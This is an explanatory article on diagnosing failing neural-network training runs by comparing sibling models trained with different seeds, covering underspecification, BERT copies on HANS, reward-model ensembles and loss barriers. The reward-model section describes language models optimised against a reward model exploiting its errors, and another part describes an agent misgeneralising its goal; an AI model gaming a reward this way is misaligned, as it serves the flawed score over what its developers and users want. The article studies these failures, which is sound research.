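# Diagnosing failing training runs by comparing what sibling models learned

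## What comparing sibling training runs means

Sibling training runs, or siblings, are training runs of a neural network that use the same architecture, data and settings and differ only in their random seed. A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Training starts from random weights and changes them in small steps to lower the loss, which measures the error on the training examples. The seed is the number that fixes the random choices in this process. Siblings nearly always finish with different weights. They often score alike on held-out examples, which are never used in training, but one may behave well and another badly on new kinds of input.

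People who compare siblings hope to predict from the models' internals, before deployment, which one will behave badly. Most of the tools come from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how networks' internal workings relate to their behaviour. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of that field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes an "interpretability gap" between what models can do and what people know about how they do it. Designers specify how a network learns but not what it learns, the survey notes, so siblings can learn different things.

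### Where the randomness comes from

Most of the randomness in training is deliberate. The program draws the starting weights at random, shuffles the training examples and feeds them in small batches. When training on images, it usually also crops and flips them at random, which is called data augmentation. Reusing the same seed reproduces these choices exactly.

Hardware adds randomness that no seed controls. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many additions in parallel, in an order that can change from run to run, and because computers round their results, a different order gives a slightly different sum. Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, could only switch this randomness off in the software library they tested, which reduced speed by about 15 per cent. Reports differ on whether training can be made fully repeatable. *On the Variance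 of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* (2023) reports that repeated runs give the same network every time when the seeds for starting weights, data order and augmentation are all fixed. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) reports identical predictions on an ordinary processor, but on a GPU the weights diverged within 100 steps with everything else held constant. The most likely explanation is that the hardware noise was off in the 2023 paper's runs but not in the 2021 paper's GPU runs.

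It matters surprisingly little which source of randomness varies between runs. Summers and Dinneen trained a small image classifier on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes, 100 times for each source while holding the others fixed. Accuracy was about 90 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.22 to 0.25 percentage points when one source varied and 0.26 when all of them did. In every case, pairs of models disagreed on 10.5 to 10.7 per cent of the test pictures. So models with nearly the same accuracy can still give different answers on about a tenth of ordinary inputs.

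The reason is that training amplifies tiny differences. The same researchers changed one starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. After three passes through the data, the altered run had reached 41.27 per cent accuracy and the original 30.85 per cent. By the end of training, the altered run was at 90.12 per cent and the original at 90.0 per cent. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) likewise found that changing a single weight early in training reliably makes two otherwise identical runs diverge, while the same change made later does not.

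If seed 3 gives a bad model on one machine, it may give a good one on another. Any diagnosis therefore has to be about the trained model rather than the seed.

### What does not count as a sibling

Sibling models must share the same settings as well as the same task and data. Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers (the architecture behind today's language models) to classify strings of parentheses. They used 18 combinations of depth, width and weight decay (a penalty that pulls weights towards zero), and trained 15 models for each, using every pairing of five sets of starting weights with three data orders. Each group of 15 is a family of siblings. No one-layer model learned to check whether the parentheses nest properly, but deeper models sometimes did. A measurement that only separated shallow models from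 deep ones would therefore predict behaviour fairly well across all 270 models, but it would be useless within a family, where every model has the same depth.

A fine-tuned model and its parent are not siblings, because fine-tuning continues the training of a finished model on new data, usually for a much shorter time. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas et al., 2025) defines "model diffing" as the study of what fine-tuning changes inside a model. This comparison is easier because fine-tuned models stay very close to their parents in their weights, according to work reviewed in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025). *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) also cites a growing literature in which fine-tuning mostly adjusts existing circuits, the parts of a network said to carry out particular behaviours, though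 Minder and colleagues find the evidence for this still inconclusive. Success at model diffing does not show that comparing siblings will work, because siblings trained from scratch do not share a trained parent. The tenth neuron of a layer in one need not correspond to the tenth neuron in the other, and most of the differences between them may have no bearing on behaviour.

An intermediate case is fine-tuning one parent many times with different seeds, as researchers did with 100 copies of the language model BERT. The resulting models are siblings of one another. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) also fine-tuned a large image model 30 times from one checkpoint, but they drew the new starting weights from three different distributions, ten runs each, so the runs are strictly three families of ten.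 Fine-tuned siblings should differ less than siblings trained from scratch, since Kwok and colleagues found that pre-trained networks are orders of magnitude more stable under small changes than randomly initialised ones.

### Failures that show and failures that do not

In-distribution (ID) data come from the same source as the training data, while out-of-distribution (OOD) data differ from it systematically. In the parentheses task of Li and colleagues, every training string either has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and nests them properly, or does neither. The OOD strings, such as "())(", have equal numbers but are not properly nested. A model can therefore classify every ID string correctly either by counting or by checking the nesting, and only the OOD strings distinguish the two methods.

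Some bad runs need no such test because they are visible failures, meaning the trouble shows in the loss or the validation score (the score on held-out ID data). *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) studied 50 language-model training runs, ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found two outliers in accuracy. Those two were also the only runs with sudden spikes in their loss. Larger samples give a rough idea of the rate. *Measuring Deep Learning Performance* (Coakley and Gundersen, 2026) ran each experiment with 100 seeds and counted the runs that fell far below their siblings. On average, there were 1.0 per hundred for image classifiers trained from scratch and 2.83 per hundred for models that forecast time series.

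A hidden failure is a run that matches its siblings on ID data but behaves badly on OOD data. Underspecification makes such failures possible. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified when it could return many models with equally good held-out scores and nothing in the procedure favours the ones that will behave well elsewhere. They distinguish this from structural failure, in which the training data reward the wrong solution, as when a skin-cancer classifier relies on the ink marks doctors have drawn around suspicious spots. Underspecification can make siblings diverge, but structural failure should affect them all in the same way, so comparing them will not expose it.

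Hidden failures also differ in how competent the failing model is. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, describe an agent that learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck. When they replaced the expert with a partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order, the agent followed it skilfully and collected penalties, a worse result than doing nothing. In their general model, two settings of the weights do equally well in training but differ at test time, and which one a run reaches depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting weights.

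### An example with two cues

In the smallest case, every input has two cues, colour and shape, each with the value +1 or −1. In training the two always agree, and the right answer is their common value. The model outputs w₁ × colour + w₂ × shape, and the loss is the squared difference between this output and the right answer.

On a training example, the output equals (w₁ + w₂) times the right answer, so the loss depends only on the sum of the weights. The slope of the loss with respect to either weight is 2(w₁ + w₂ − 1). Gradient descent, the standard training method, moves each weight against its slope, so it adds the same amount to both at every step. The sum therefore goes to 1, while the difference w₁ − w₂ stays at its initial value.

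Two siblings, A and B, have seeds that give them mirror-image starting weights. With a step size of 0.1, the first step adds 0.16 to every weight, and each later step moves the sum of the weights 40 per cent of the remaining distance to 1.

| | Start (w₁, w₂) | End (w₁, w₂) | Output when both cues are +1 | Output when colour is +1 and shape is −1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sibling A | (0.5, −0.3) | (0.9, 0.1) | 1 | 0.8 |
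| Sibling B | (−0.3, 0.5) | (0.1, 0.9) | 1 | −0.8 |

The siblings agree on all training data but give opposite answers wherever the cues conflict. Neither more training nor a larger held-out set of the same kind would reveal this difference.

This is a special case of a result in *Neural Network Approximation* (2020). For linear models with more weights than data points, gradient descent ends at the smallest weights that fit the data, plus whatever part of the starting weights has no effect on the training outputs. Here the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5), and the leftover part of A's start is (0.4, −0.4). The result does not carry over directly to neural networks, though something close to it holds for very wide ones. Weight decay would shrink the leftover part and bring A and B closer together.

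Real cues are seldom so evenly matched. In *Which Shortcut Cues Will DNNs Choose?*, Scimeca, Oh and colleagues (2021) trained image classifiers on simple geometric figures in which colour, shape and other cues predicted the label equally well, then tested them on figures whose cues conflicted. All three architectures they tried relied overwhelmingly on colour, and the ranking of the cues barely changed across ten random starts. If the designer had wanted shape, all ten siblings would have failed in the same way, and comparing them would have revealed nothing. An underspecified task therefore allows siblings to disagree but does not guarantee that they will.

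### Mechanisms and explanations

A mechanism is the internal computation by which a model produces a behaviour. In the two-cue model, one can read the weights and see that A relies on colour. In a network with millions of weights, people depend on an explanation, which is an interpretability method's description of the mechanism. This description can be wrong or unstable.

A sparse autoencoder is an auxiliary network that breaks a model's internal activity into a long list of candidate features. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained several on the same part of one language model, Llama 3 8B, with the same data, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. Just 30 per cent of the features were common to the different seeds. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) softens this result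 somewhat by finding that the features that fail to recur matter little individually and reflect underlying structure that does recur. A more basic problem is that two siblings with different explanations may have the same mechanism. In the experiments of *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), several different circuits could reproduce the same behaviour of one network, and one circuit could have several interpretations.

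### The argument in five premises

The case for finding hidden failures by comparing siblings rests on five premises, and it needs all of them.

1. Siblings with equal validation scores can differ on OOD data.
2. The difference leaves a trace in their internals that ID data can reveal.
3. The trace exceeds the baseline difference, which is how much healthy siblings, or repeated explanations of one model, differ anyway.
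4. There is some way to tell which side of the difference is the bad one.
5. The comparison catches failures that direct testing would miss, or catches them more cheaply.

The two-cue model satisfies premise 1 by construction, and it also satisfies premise 2. When both cues are +1, A and B both output 1, but colour contributes 0.9 of that output in A and only 0.1 in B. Inspecting the terms of the sum on an ordinary training input is enough to reveal this difference. Whether real networks also satisfy the premises is an empirical question.

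Premise 3 is harder than it looks, even here. A sibling with weights (0.9, 0.1) and one with (0.6, 0.4) both follow colour in every conflict. Siblings at (0.55, 0.45) and (0.45, 0.55) are only a third as far apart, yet they give opposite answers. The size of an internal difference therefore means little until one knows which differences matter and how large the harmless ones usually are. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) compares checking for harmless variation to measuring one object twice, to learn the ruler's precision, before declaring that two objects differ in length. In that project, benchmark scores varied between training runs by about twice the error bar people usually quote.

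Nothing in the example settles premise 4, because A and B are mirror images and neither their weights nor their training data show whether colour or shape was the intended cue. Someone has to supply that knowledge. *Early Cue Precision Shapes Visual Shortcut Learning in Controlled Cue-Manipulation Benchmarks* (2026) uses pictures in which an object and its surface texture indicate different classes, and an answer that follows the object counts as accurate only because the experimenters decided that the object is what matters. A majority vote among siblings can't replace that knowledge, because all ten siblings in a family can share one shortcut. Even a direct measurement of quality can mislead. *On the Extreme Variance of Certified Local Robustness Across Model Seeds* (2026) examines siblings for which a proof guarantees that small changes to an input leave the answer unchanged, and checks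 whether the seeds that do best on one test set also do best on a second. They largely did for handwritten digits, but for images of frost on Mars the correlation fell as low as 31.1 per cent.

As for premise 5, a single input with conflicting cues can expose the difference between A and B without anyone inspecting the models' internals. Anyone who can name the conflict in advance can usually test for it. Comparison has an advantage only when the right test input is hard to produce or nobody has thought of it. In the latter case, premise 4 also becomes harder to satisfy, because someone who doesn't know what the siblings disagree about will struggle to say which is right. The most promising solution is probably to use the comparison to find what differs inside the models, work out which inputs would reveal that difference in their behavior, and then test those inputs directly.

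## Equal test scores, different behaviour

Premise 1 is that siblings with equal validation scores can differ on OOD data. Researchers have tested this with images, text and reward models by training many siblings, confirming that their ID scores match and then testing them on inputs unlike the training data. The results support the premise, but the size of the effect ranges from a fraction of a percentage point to most of the scale, and some of the variation that people attribute to the seed is noise from small test sets.

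### Underspecification, overfitting and the Rashomon effect

D'Amour and colleagues define underspecification precisely using a model's risk, which is its expected loss on new examples from the training distribution P. A held-out test set estimates this risk. Models are "equally good" if their risks are similar and close to the best achievable, and problems arise when these models behave differently outside P.

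This also happens outside neural networks, for example in a textbook epidemic model with a transmission rate β and an average duration of infection D. Early in an outbreak, infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference. A β of 0.5 with a D of 5 days fits them as well as a β of 0.4 with a D of 10 days, since both give 0.3 per day. The pair that the fitting procedure returns depends on its starting point. In a simulation by D'Amour and colleagues, two fits that matched the early data equally well predicted peaks orders of magnitude apart.

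Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, define a degree of underspecification. Among all the models an architecture can express, they look for the largest subset whose members have low training and validation risk but disagree with one another on nearly every out-of-distribution input. The degree of underspecification is that subset's share of the total volume of models. Read literally, this definition is too strict for the two-class problems it covers. With only two classes, at least two of any three models must agree on each input, so three models can't all disagree with one another nearly everywhere. Teney and colleagues also use a looser, more practical measure, which is the number of models they can train that fit the data while relying on different features.

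An overfitted model does well on its training examples and badly on held-out examples from the same source, so overfitting shows up in the validation score. Underspecification is a different problem because it concerns models that do well on those held-out examples.

The Rashomon effect, the existence of many models that fit the same data about equally well, is much closer. Teney and colleagues call it almost synonymous with underspecification, except that it doesn't cover OOD data. A related term, predictive multiplicity, describes equally accurate models that give conflicting answers on ID inputs, like the CIFAR-10 siblings that disagreed on a tenth of ordinary pictures. Those siblings made different mistakes but about the same number of them, whereas Premise 1 requires one sibling to do systematically worse than another once the inputs change.

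### Damaged pictures and unfamiliar cameras

D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, 50 times on the ImageNet photo collection, changing only the seed. They also used the 30 fine-tuned copies of a larger model, BiT. They then ran stress tests, which use inputs chosen to expose a particular weakness. ImageNet-C contains ImageNet validation pictures with artificial damage, here at its most severe level. ObjectNet contains new photographs of familiar objects in varied settings and positions.

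| Test | ResNet-50: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) | BiT: mean accuracy, % (standard deviation) |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, undamaged | 75.9 (0.1) | 86.2 (0.1) |
| Pixelation | 19.7 (2.4) | 55.5 (0.8) |
| Contrast | 9.1 (0.8) | 46.2 (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0 (0.7) | 51.5 (0.8) |
| Brightness | 60.7 (0.3) | 72.3 (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9 (0.2) | 52.0 (0.5) |

The accuracy of the ResNet-50 siblings varied more than twenty times as much on pixelated pictures as on undamaged ones. Accuracy on undamaged pictures did not predict accuracy on damaged ones, since every correlation with an ImageNet-C test was weak enough that its true value could be zero. It predicted ObjectNet accuracy somewhat better, with a rank correlation of 0.47 for BiT. Pairs of ResNet-50 siblings disagreed on 51 per cent of ObjectNet pictures, compared with about 25 per cent of ImageNet pictures from the same classes.

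These differences are real, but few people would say they separate a good model from a bad one. A ResNet-50 sibling two standard deviations below average gets about 15 per cent of pixelated pictures right and an average one about 20 per cent, so neither is fit for use on such pictures.

There may also be no single bad sibling, because each can fail on different inputs. D'Amour and colleagues analysed a simplified network whose first layer stays random and whose second layer learns. In very large networks of this type, siblings have indistinguishable ID error, but for any one of them there is a small shift of the inputs that roughly triples its error and hardly affects the others. Predicting which sibling will fail therefore requires knowing what kind of new input to expect.

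The medical experiments are smaller, with ten models each. One set of models was trained to detect diabetic retinopathy, a form of eye damage, in retinal photographs from four types of camera, then stress-tested on a fifth. The models' accuracy varied more on the new camera than on the standard test set. The new camera supplied only 287 images, against 3,712 in the standard set, but D'Amour and colleagues found that sample size probably did not explain the extra spread (p = 0.007). Two of the models also had nearly identical calibration, the match between predicted probabilities and how often the disease is present, on the four familiar cameras but markedly different calibration on the fifth. A clinic that bought the new camera would get different risk estimates depending on which sibling it had installed, and tests on the old cameras would not have revealed the difference.

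The evidence from the other set, which classifies skin conditions, is weaker. Accuracy seemed to vary more between siblings for some skin types than overall, but the variation was consistent with chance for types II, III and V, and less so for type IV (p = 0.03). With four skin types tested, chance alone would produce at least one result that strong about 11 per cent of the time, and D'Amour and colleagues call the finding exploratory. The test also uses the ordinary test set, divided by skin type, so unlike the new-camera test it doesn't involve new kinds of input.

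### A hundred copies of BERT

A far larger effect appeared in language processing. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT 100 times on MNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs. For each pair, the model must decide whether the first sentence (the premise) implies the second (the hypothesis), contradicts it or does neither. All 100 runs started from the same pre-trained BERT weights and differed only in the order of the training examples and the starting weights of the small classifier on top.

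On the MNLI development set, which was not used in training, every copy scored between 83.6 and 84.8 per cent. On average, two copies gave the same label to 93.1 per cent of the examples. All 100 copies were right on 6,526 of the 9,815 examples, and all were wrong on 526.

The OOD test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that use shortcuts instead of grammar. It targets three shortcuts, which assume that a premise implies any sentence made from its words (lexical overlap), any unbroken stretch of it, or any complete clause or phrase within it. Each shortcut gives the right answer on some HANS pairs and the wrong answer on others. A model that relied entirely on the shortcuts would always answer that the premise implies the hypothesis, so it would score 100 per cent on one half of HANS and zero on the other.

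The copies differed most on pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer. HANS has five kinds of such pairs, and guessing would score 50 per cent on each.

| Kind of pair | Example: premise / false conclusion | Lowest, % | Highest, % | Mean, % | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subject-object swap | The cook visited the pilot / The pilot visited the cook | 0 | 66 | 19 | 17 |
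| Preposition | The pilot near the guard saw the cook / The cook saw the guard | 4 | 76 | 41 | 18 |
| Relative clause | The cook saw the pilot who the guard trusted / The pilot saw the guard | 9 | 67 | 33 | 14 |
| Conjunction | The cook saw the pilot and the guard / The pilot saw the guard | 12 | 72 | 45 | 15 |
| Passive | The pilot was stopped by the cook / The pilot stopped the cook | 0 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

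One copy got every subject-object swap wrong and another got two-thirds right, although their MNLI scores were at most 1.2 points apart. This clearly demonstrates premise 1. McCoy and colleagues suggest that the loss has many minima that the model is equally likely to reach. If so, the copies may have settled in different ones.

Still, the typical copy was bad and the best was mediocre, so comparing siblings could at most have helped someone pick a mediocre one. All 100 copies failed almost completely on passives, so comparing them would not have revealed this failure.

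D'Amour and colleagues found a subtler divergence in a separate set of 100 BERT models, made by pre-training five times and fine-tuning each result 20 times. On one task, working out which person in a sentence a pronoun refers to, all the models scored between 96.0 and 96.5 per cent. But they differed in how strongly they linked professions with gender. The correlation between a model's associations and the real share of women in each job ranged from 0.26 to 0.51, and it was almost unrelated to the model's accuracy.

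Sometimes most siblings succeed and a few fail, and this is when a diagnosis would be most useful. Tartaglini, Feucht and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Can Learn Generalizable Same-Different Visual Relations*, fine-tuned image models to judge whether two objects are identical. After fine-tuning on squiggly outlines, most seeds of one pre-trained transformer were nearly perfect on handwritten characters, coloured shapes and photographs, but one of the five did much worse. Two of five seeds did much worse when a ResNet was fine-tuned on handwritten characters. No other combination of model and training data split in this way. Five runs are too few to estimate the true failure rate precisely, since one failure in five is compatible with a rate from about 1 to 72 per cent.

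### How much of the variation is noise

Two equally good siblings rarely get exactly the same score on a finite test. *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets* argues that this effect accounts for nearly all the seed variation in ordinary benchmarks. If that were also true of OOD tests, premise 1 would fail.

The argument separates a model's error rate on its test set from its error rate on the whole distribution that supplied the test set. Both vary from run to run. For a test set of n examples, their variances have this relation, on average over possible test sets:

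Var(test-set error) = (1 − 1/n) × Var(distribution error) + V/n

Here V is the run-to-run variance of the error on a single example, averaged over examples. If a share ε of the runs gets an example wrong, the variance for that example is ε(1 − ε). The first term reflects real differences in quality. The second reflects luck, because on a hard example some siblings happen to be right and others wrong, and in a small test set these accidents don't cancel out. Anyone with many runs can estimate V/n from the test results, subtract it from the observed variance and multiply by n/(n − 1) to recover the variance due to real differences.

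Suppose a test has 100 examples. Every sibling gets the same 80 right, and for each of the other 20, a random half of the siblings get it wrong. V is then 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, and V/n is 0.0005, which corresponds to a standard deviation of 2.2 percentage points. If the observed scores have that standard deviation, the siblings are equally good. If the observed standard deviation is 5 points, the real differences have a standard deviation of about 4.5.

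The paper applied this to 60,000 trainings of a CIFAR-10 classifier. Accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.149 points on the test set, but an estimated standard deviation of only 0.033 points on the whole distribution. The quarter of runs that did best on one half of the test set beat the average by just 0.02 points on the other half, so their advantage was mostly luck.

The paper reports mixed results from fine-tuning two sizes of BERT 1,000 times each to recognise paraphrases. For BERT-Base, test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.80 points, and the distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.21. For BERT-Large, the figures were 2.24 and 2.08. About 7 per cent of the variance was therefore real for the smaller model and about 86 per cent for the larger one, so the objection fails when training is unstable. This exception gives premise 1 little support, however, because the BERT-Large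 runs differed on ID data, by more than 15 points at the extreme, and a decent validation set would reveal the bad ones.

Sibling models' scores vary more when the test data differs in kind from the training data. The paper trained 1,000 copies of ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on ImageNet. The distribution-wise standard deviation was 0.034 points on ordinary ImageNet pictures, but 0.179 on ObjectNet and 0.257 on ImageNet-Sketch, which contains drawings. The siblings that did well on drawings were no better than the rest on ObjectNet, which fits the idea that each sibling has its own weakness.

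The same formula can be used to check the earlier results. V is at most 0.25, so independent errors on n examples produce a standard deviation of at most 0.5/√n. ImageNet-C has 50,000 pictures for each kind of damage, so the limit is about 0.2 points. The spread of 2.4 points on pixelated pictures is far above this limit, but the spreads for brightness are close enough to it that they could be mostly noise. For HANS, independent errors could produce a standard deviation of 17 points only if the test had fewer than nine sentence pairs.

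So the objection explains most of the differences between stable siblings on ID data, but not those on OOD data. It even supports premise 1, which requires siblings that are truly equal on ID data, by showing that ordinary training often produces them. It also implies that picking the sibling with the best validation score is usually pointless.

### Reward models that differ by seed

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people are likely to prefer them, and developers use the scores to train the language model or to choose among its answers. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, trained 25 reward models for each combination of three tasks and three model sizes. To produce each group of 25, they pre-trained a model five times with different seeds, then fine-tuned each result five times. The standard deviation of in-distribution accuracy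 within each group was between 0.3 and 1.2 points.

The reward models behaved differently when used to select the best of several candidate answers. When one model selected an answer, the others gave it a lower score than that model did, and models with a different pre-training seed gave it the lowest scores. The gap persisted as the models grew from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. For both summaries and dialogue, two reward models from different pre-training runs selected different answers from 16 candidates more than half the time. This supports the expectation that siblings trained from scratch differ more than fine-tuned copies of one parent.

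Optimising against a reward model produces unusual inputs without anyone having to supply them. The highest-scoring answer is often one that the reward model overrates, and a developer who searches harder for high scores finds more such answers. When Eisenstein and colleagues trained a language model against one reward model, agreement among all the reward models fell further, particularly when the language model drifted far from its starting point.

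Reward models are usually trained on pairs of answers, and the predicted preference depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding the same constant to every score for a given prompt doesn't change any prediction. Eisenstein and colleagues added a small penalty to training so that this constant would no longer be arbitrary. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) later checked for its effect directly by training ten scoring layers on top of one frozen language model, Gemma-2B-it, and found that the difference in score between the preferred and the rejected answer also varied substantially between layers. Constants alone can't explain this variation, but differences of scale could, because a layer that doubled every score would still rank all answers in the same order.

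Combining five reward models into one score reduced exploitation of their errors but did not end it, because all five shared some errors. For example, language models trained for helpfulness still overused formulaic answer formats. As with BERT and the passives, comparing the siblings would not have revealed these shared errors.

### Language models in 2025 and 2026

In *Shortcut Before Circuit*, Liao and Liang (2026) tested premise 1 under tighter control than earlier work. They trained small transformers, with 26 million parameters, on an artificial language. Each document states an attribute's old value several times and then its new value once, followed by a question about the current value. A model can answer by choosing either the most recent value or the rarest one. Both rules give the same answer on every training document, just as colour and shape do in the two-cue model.

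Liao and Liang separated the rules by editing test documents so that the old value appeared once and the new value several times, without changing the right answer. If the edit raises the odds a model gives the old value, the model is responding to rarity. They trained three seeds in each of 25 settings, which differed in how often the old value appeared and how far the question was from the last update. All 75 models were at least 99.9 per cent accurate, but the share of documents on which a model responded to rarity differed by more than 0.3 between seeds in 13 of the 25 settings. In the most extreme setting, the three shares were 0.098, 0.477 and 0.977, with a sampling error of about 0.025. Rerunning a seed reproduced the training exactly, so hardware noise did not cause the differences.

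The measure tracks shifts in the odds, and a model can shift towards the wrong value and still answer correctly. The result therefore shows that siblings rely on different cues, not that any of them fails. The share also drifted within a single run (median standard deviation 0.069 across later checkpoints, maximum 0.303), so part of the gap between two siblings may depend on when training stopped. Across seeds, models consistently learned to look up the right attribute sooner when the old value appeared more often, and averaged over seeds, they also tended to respond more to rarity.

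Seeds still matter in much larger models, though in the clearest case the failure was visible in the model's outputs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* fine-tuned a 35-billion-parameter model to reason in Greek and got benchmark scores of 76.2, 68.7 and 76.4 from three seeds. The run that scored 68.7 also failed to give its answer in the requested form on 41 per cent of questions, compared with 10 and 3 per cent for the others. Three runs give only a rough estimate of the spread, and the 95 per cent interval for the standard deviation is 2.3 to 27.7 points. All three runs almost always reasoned in Greek, and at similar length.

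Safety scores can also differ between sibling models. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) fine-tuned five copies of each model on each dataset, changing only the seed, and measured how harmful their answers were. In the most extreme case, a Llama model with about a billion parameters could score 0.73 or 0.82, where higher means more harmful. Part of that gap comes from randomness in generating the answers rather than in training.

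Most gaps are small, however. *From Parallels to Divergence* (2026) tested whether language models assign higher probability to grammatical sentences than to ungrammatical ones, for 34 grammatical phenomena and 96 training configurations with three seeds each. On a learning score derived from accuracy, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.020, and 90 per cent of the gaps were no larger than 0.160. Gaps may be smaller in larger models. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) found that the predictions of larger models become more alike again late in pre-training, while those of smaller models never do. In the grammar tests, the few phenomena on which seeds disagreed most also tended to be the ones the models had learned least well. Two of them had an average accuracy of about 75 per cent, where guessing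 would give 50 per cent.

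## Loss barriers between siblings

Premise 2 is that the difference between siblings leaves a trace in their internals that ID data can reveal. One place to look is the loss at weights between those of two siblings. Averaging the siblings' weights, or mixing them in another proportion, gives a network that can be run on ordinary validation data. If every mixture works about as well as the siblings, researchers call the pair linearly mode connected, where a "mode" is a low-loss point where training ends. If the loss rises in between, there is a loss barrier.

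### Measuring a barrier

Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the weights of two siblings and L(θ) the loss at weights θ. The straight line between the siblings consists of the points αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂, with α running from 0 to 1. The barrier height is the most by which the loss on this line exceeds the level interpolated from its ends:

BH(θ₁, θ₂) = max over α of [L(αθ₁ + (1 − α)θ₂) − (αL(θ₁) + (1 − α)L(θ₂))]

Suppose the siblings have losses of 0.40 and 0.44, and the network halfway between them has a loss of 0.62. The interpolated level at that point is 0.42, so the network's loss is 0.20 above it. If no other point on the line exceeds its interpolated level by more, the barrier height is 0.20.

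This measure can miss a bump inside a dip. Suppose the loss starts at 0.40, falls to 0.30 a quarter of the way along, climbs to 0.42 at the middle, falls to 0.30 again and ends at 0.44. No point lies above the interpolated level, so the barrier height is zero, yet there are clearly two separate valleys. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, therefore use the convexity gap, which is the greatest barrier height on any stretch of the line:

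CG(θ₁, θ₂) = max over β and γ of BH(βθ₁ + (1 − β)θ₂, γθ₁ + (1 − γ)θ₂)

Here, the barrier between the two low points is 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, which is the convexity gap of the whole line.

The line has to be straight, because curved paths of low loss join most pairs of trained networks. Juneja and colleagues found such a path between two copies of BERT, one that did well on HANS, which tests for reliance on grammatical shortcuts, and one that did badly. The in-distribution loss stayed almost constant along the path, while the loss on HANS rose and fell. A basin is therefore a region where a straight line between any two models crosses no barrier.

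### Why the order of the neurons matters

A loss barrier can separate two networks that compute the same function. Take a network with one input, x, and two hidden neurons. Each neuron multiplies x by an incoming weight, replaces a negative result with zero, and multiplies that by an outgoing weight. The network outputs the sum of the two results. In sibling A, both weights of the first neuron are 1 and both weights of the second are −1, so the output equals x. Sibling B has the same two neurons in the opposite order, so it also outputs x. Halfway between A and B, every weight is 0, so the network always outputs 0. If the correct output is x and the inputs are +1 and −1, both siblings have a mean squared error of 0 and the midpoint has a mean squared error of 1.

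Reordering a layer's neurons along with their weights is called a permutation and never changes what the network computes. A layer of 512 neurons has more than 10^1166 possible orders. Since the starting weights are random, nothing steers two siblings trained from scratch toward the same order.

In 2021 Entezari and colleagues conjectured that differences in neuron order explain the barriers. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) describes the conjecture as saying that two training runs are likely to be linearly connected after a suitable permutation of one of them. Git Re-Basin, published by Ainsworth and colleagues in 2022, offers three methods for finding that permutation. One pairs neurons that respond alike to the same inputs, another pairs neurons with similar weights, and a third adjusts the pairing to lower the loss of the mixed network. According to *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity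 for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025), Git Re-Basin removed the barrier completely between slightly modified ResNets. It did not work for every network, however. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025) reports that a small ResNet had to be about 32 times its usual width for the method to succeed, and *On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) notes that connectivity gets worse with depth.

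Fine-tuned copies of one parent usually need no such alignment. They start with the same neurons in the same places, and fine-tuning is normally too short for neurons to exchange roles. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) says that linear connections commonly appear in two settings, when models share early training and when they have been aligned. Juneja and colleagues checked whether fine-tuned BERTs needed alignment by applying a Git Re-Basin method to the neurons within each attention head, and the best match it found left every neuron where it was. Mismatched neuron order therefore probably doesn't cause the barriers between those models, although the search could have missed a better permutation.

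### Two basins among a hundred BERTs

Juneja and colleagues studied the 100 copies of BERT that McCoy and colleagues had fine-tuned on MNLI, whose HANS scores varied widely. Earlier work on images suggested that all copies of one parent would share a basin. Juneja and colleagues first compared the five copies that did best on the HANS pairs where lexical overlap gives the wrong answer with the five that did worst. The good copies connected well to one another, and so did the bad ones, but lines from a good copy to a bad one crossed a barrier in the MNLI loss.

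They then computed the convexity gap for every pair of the 100 copies, measuring the loss on 512 MNLI validation examples at every tenth of the line between the two. Next they applied spectral clustering, which treats the models as a network with strong links between close neighbours and divides it where the links are weak. This produced clusters of 88 and 12 copies. A copy's position is its distance from the centre of one cluster minus its distance from the centre of the other.

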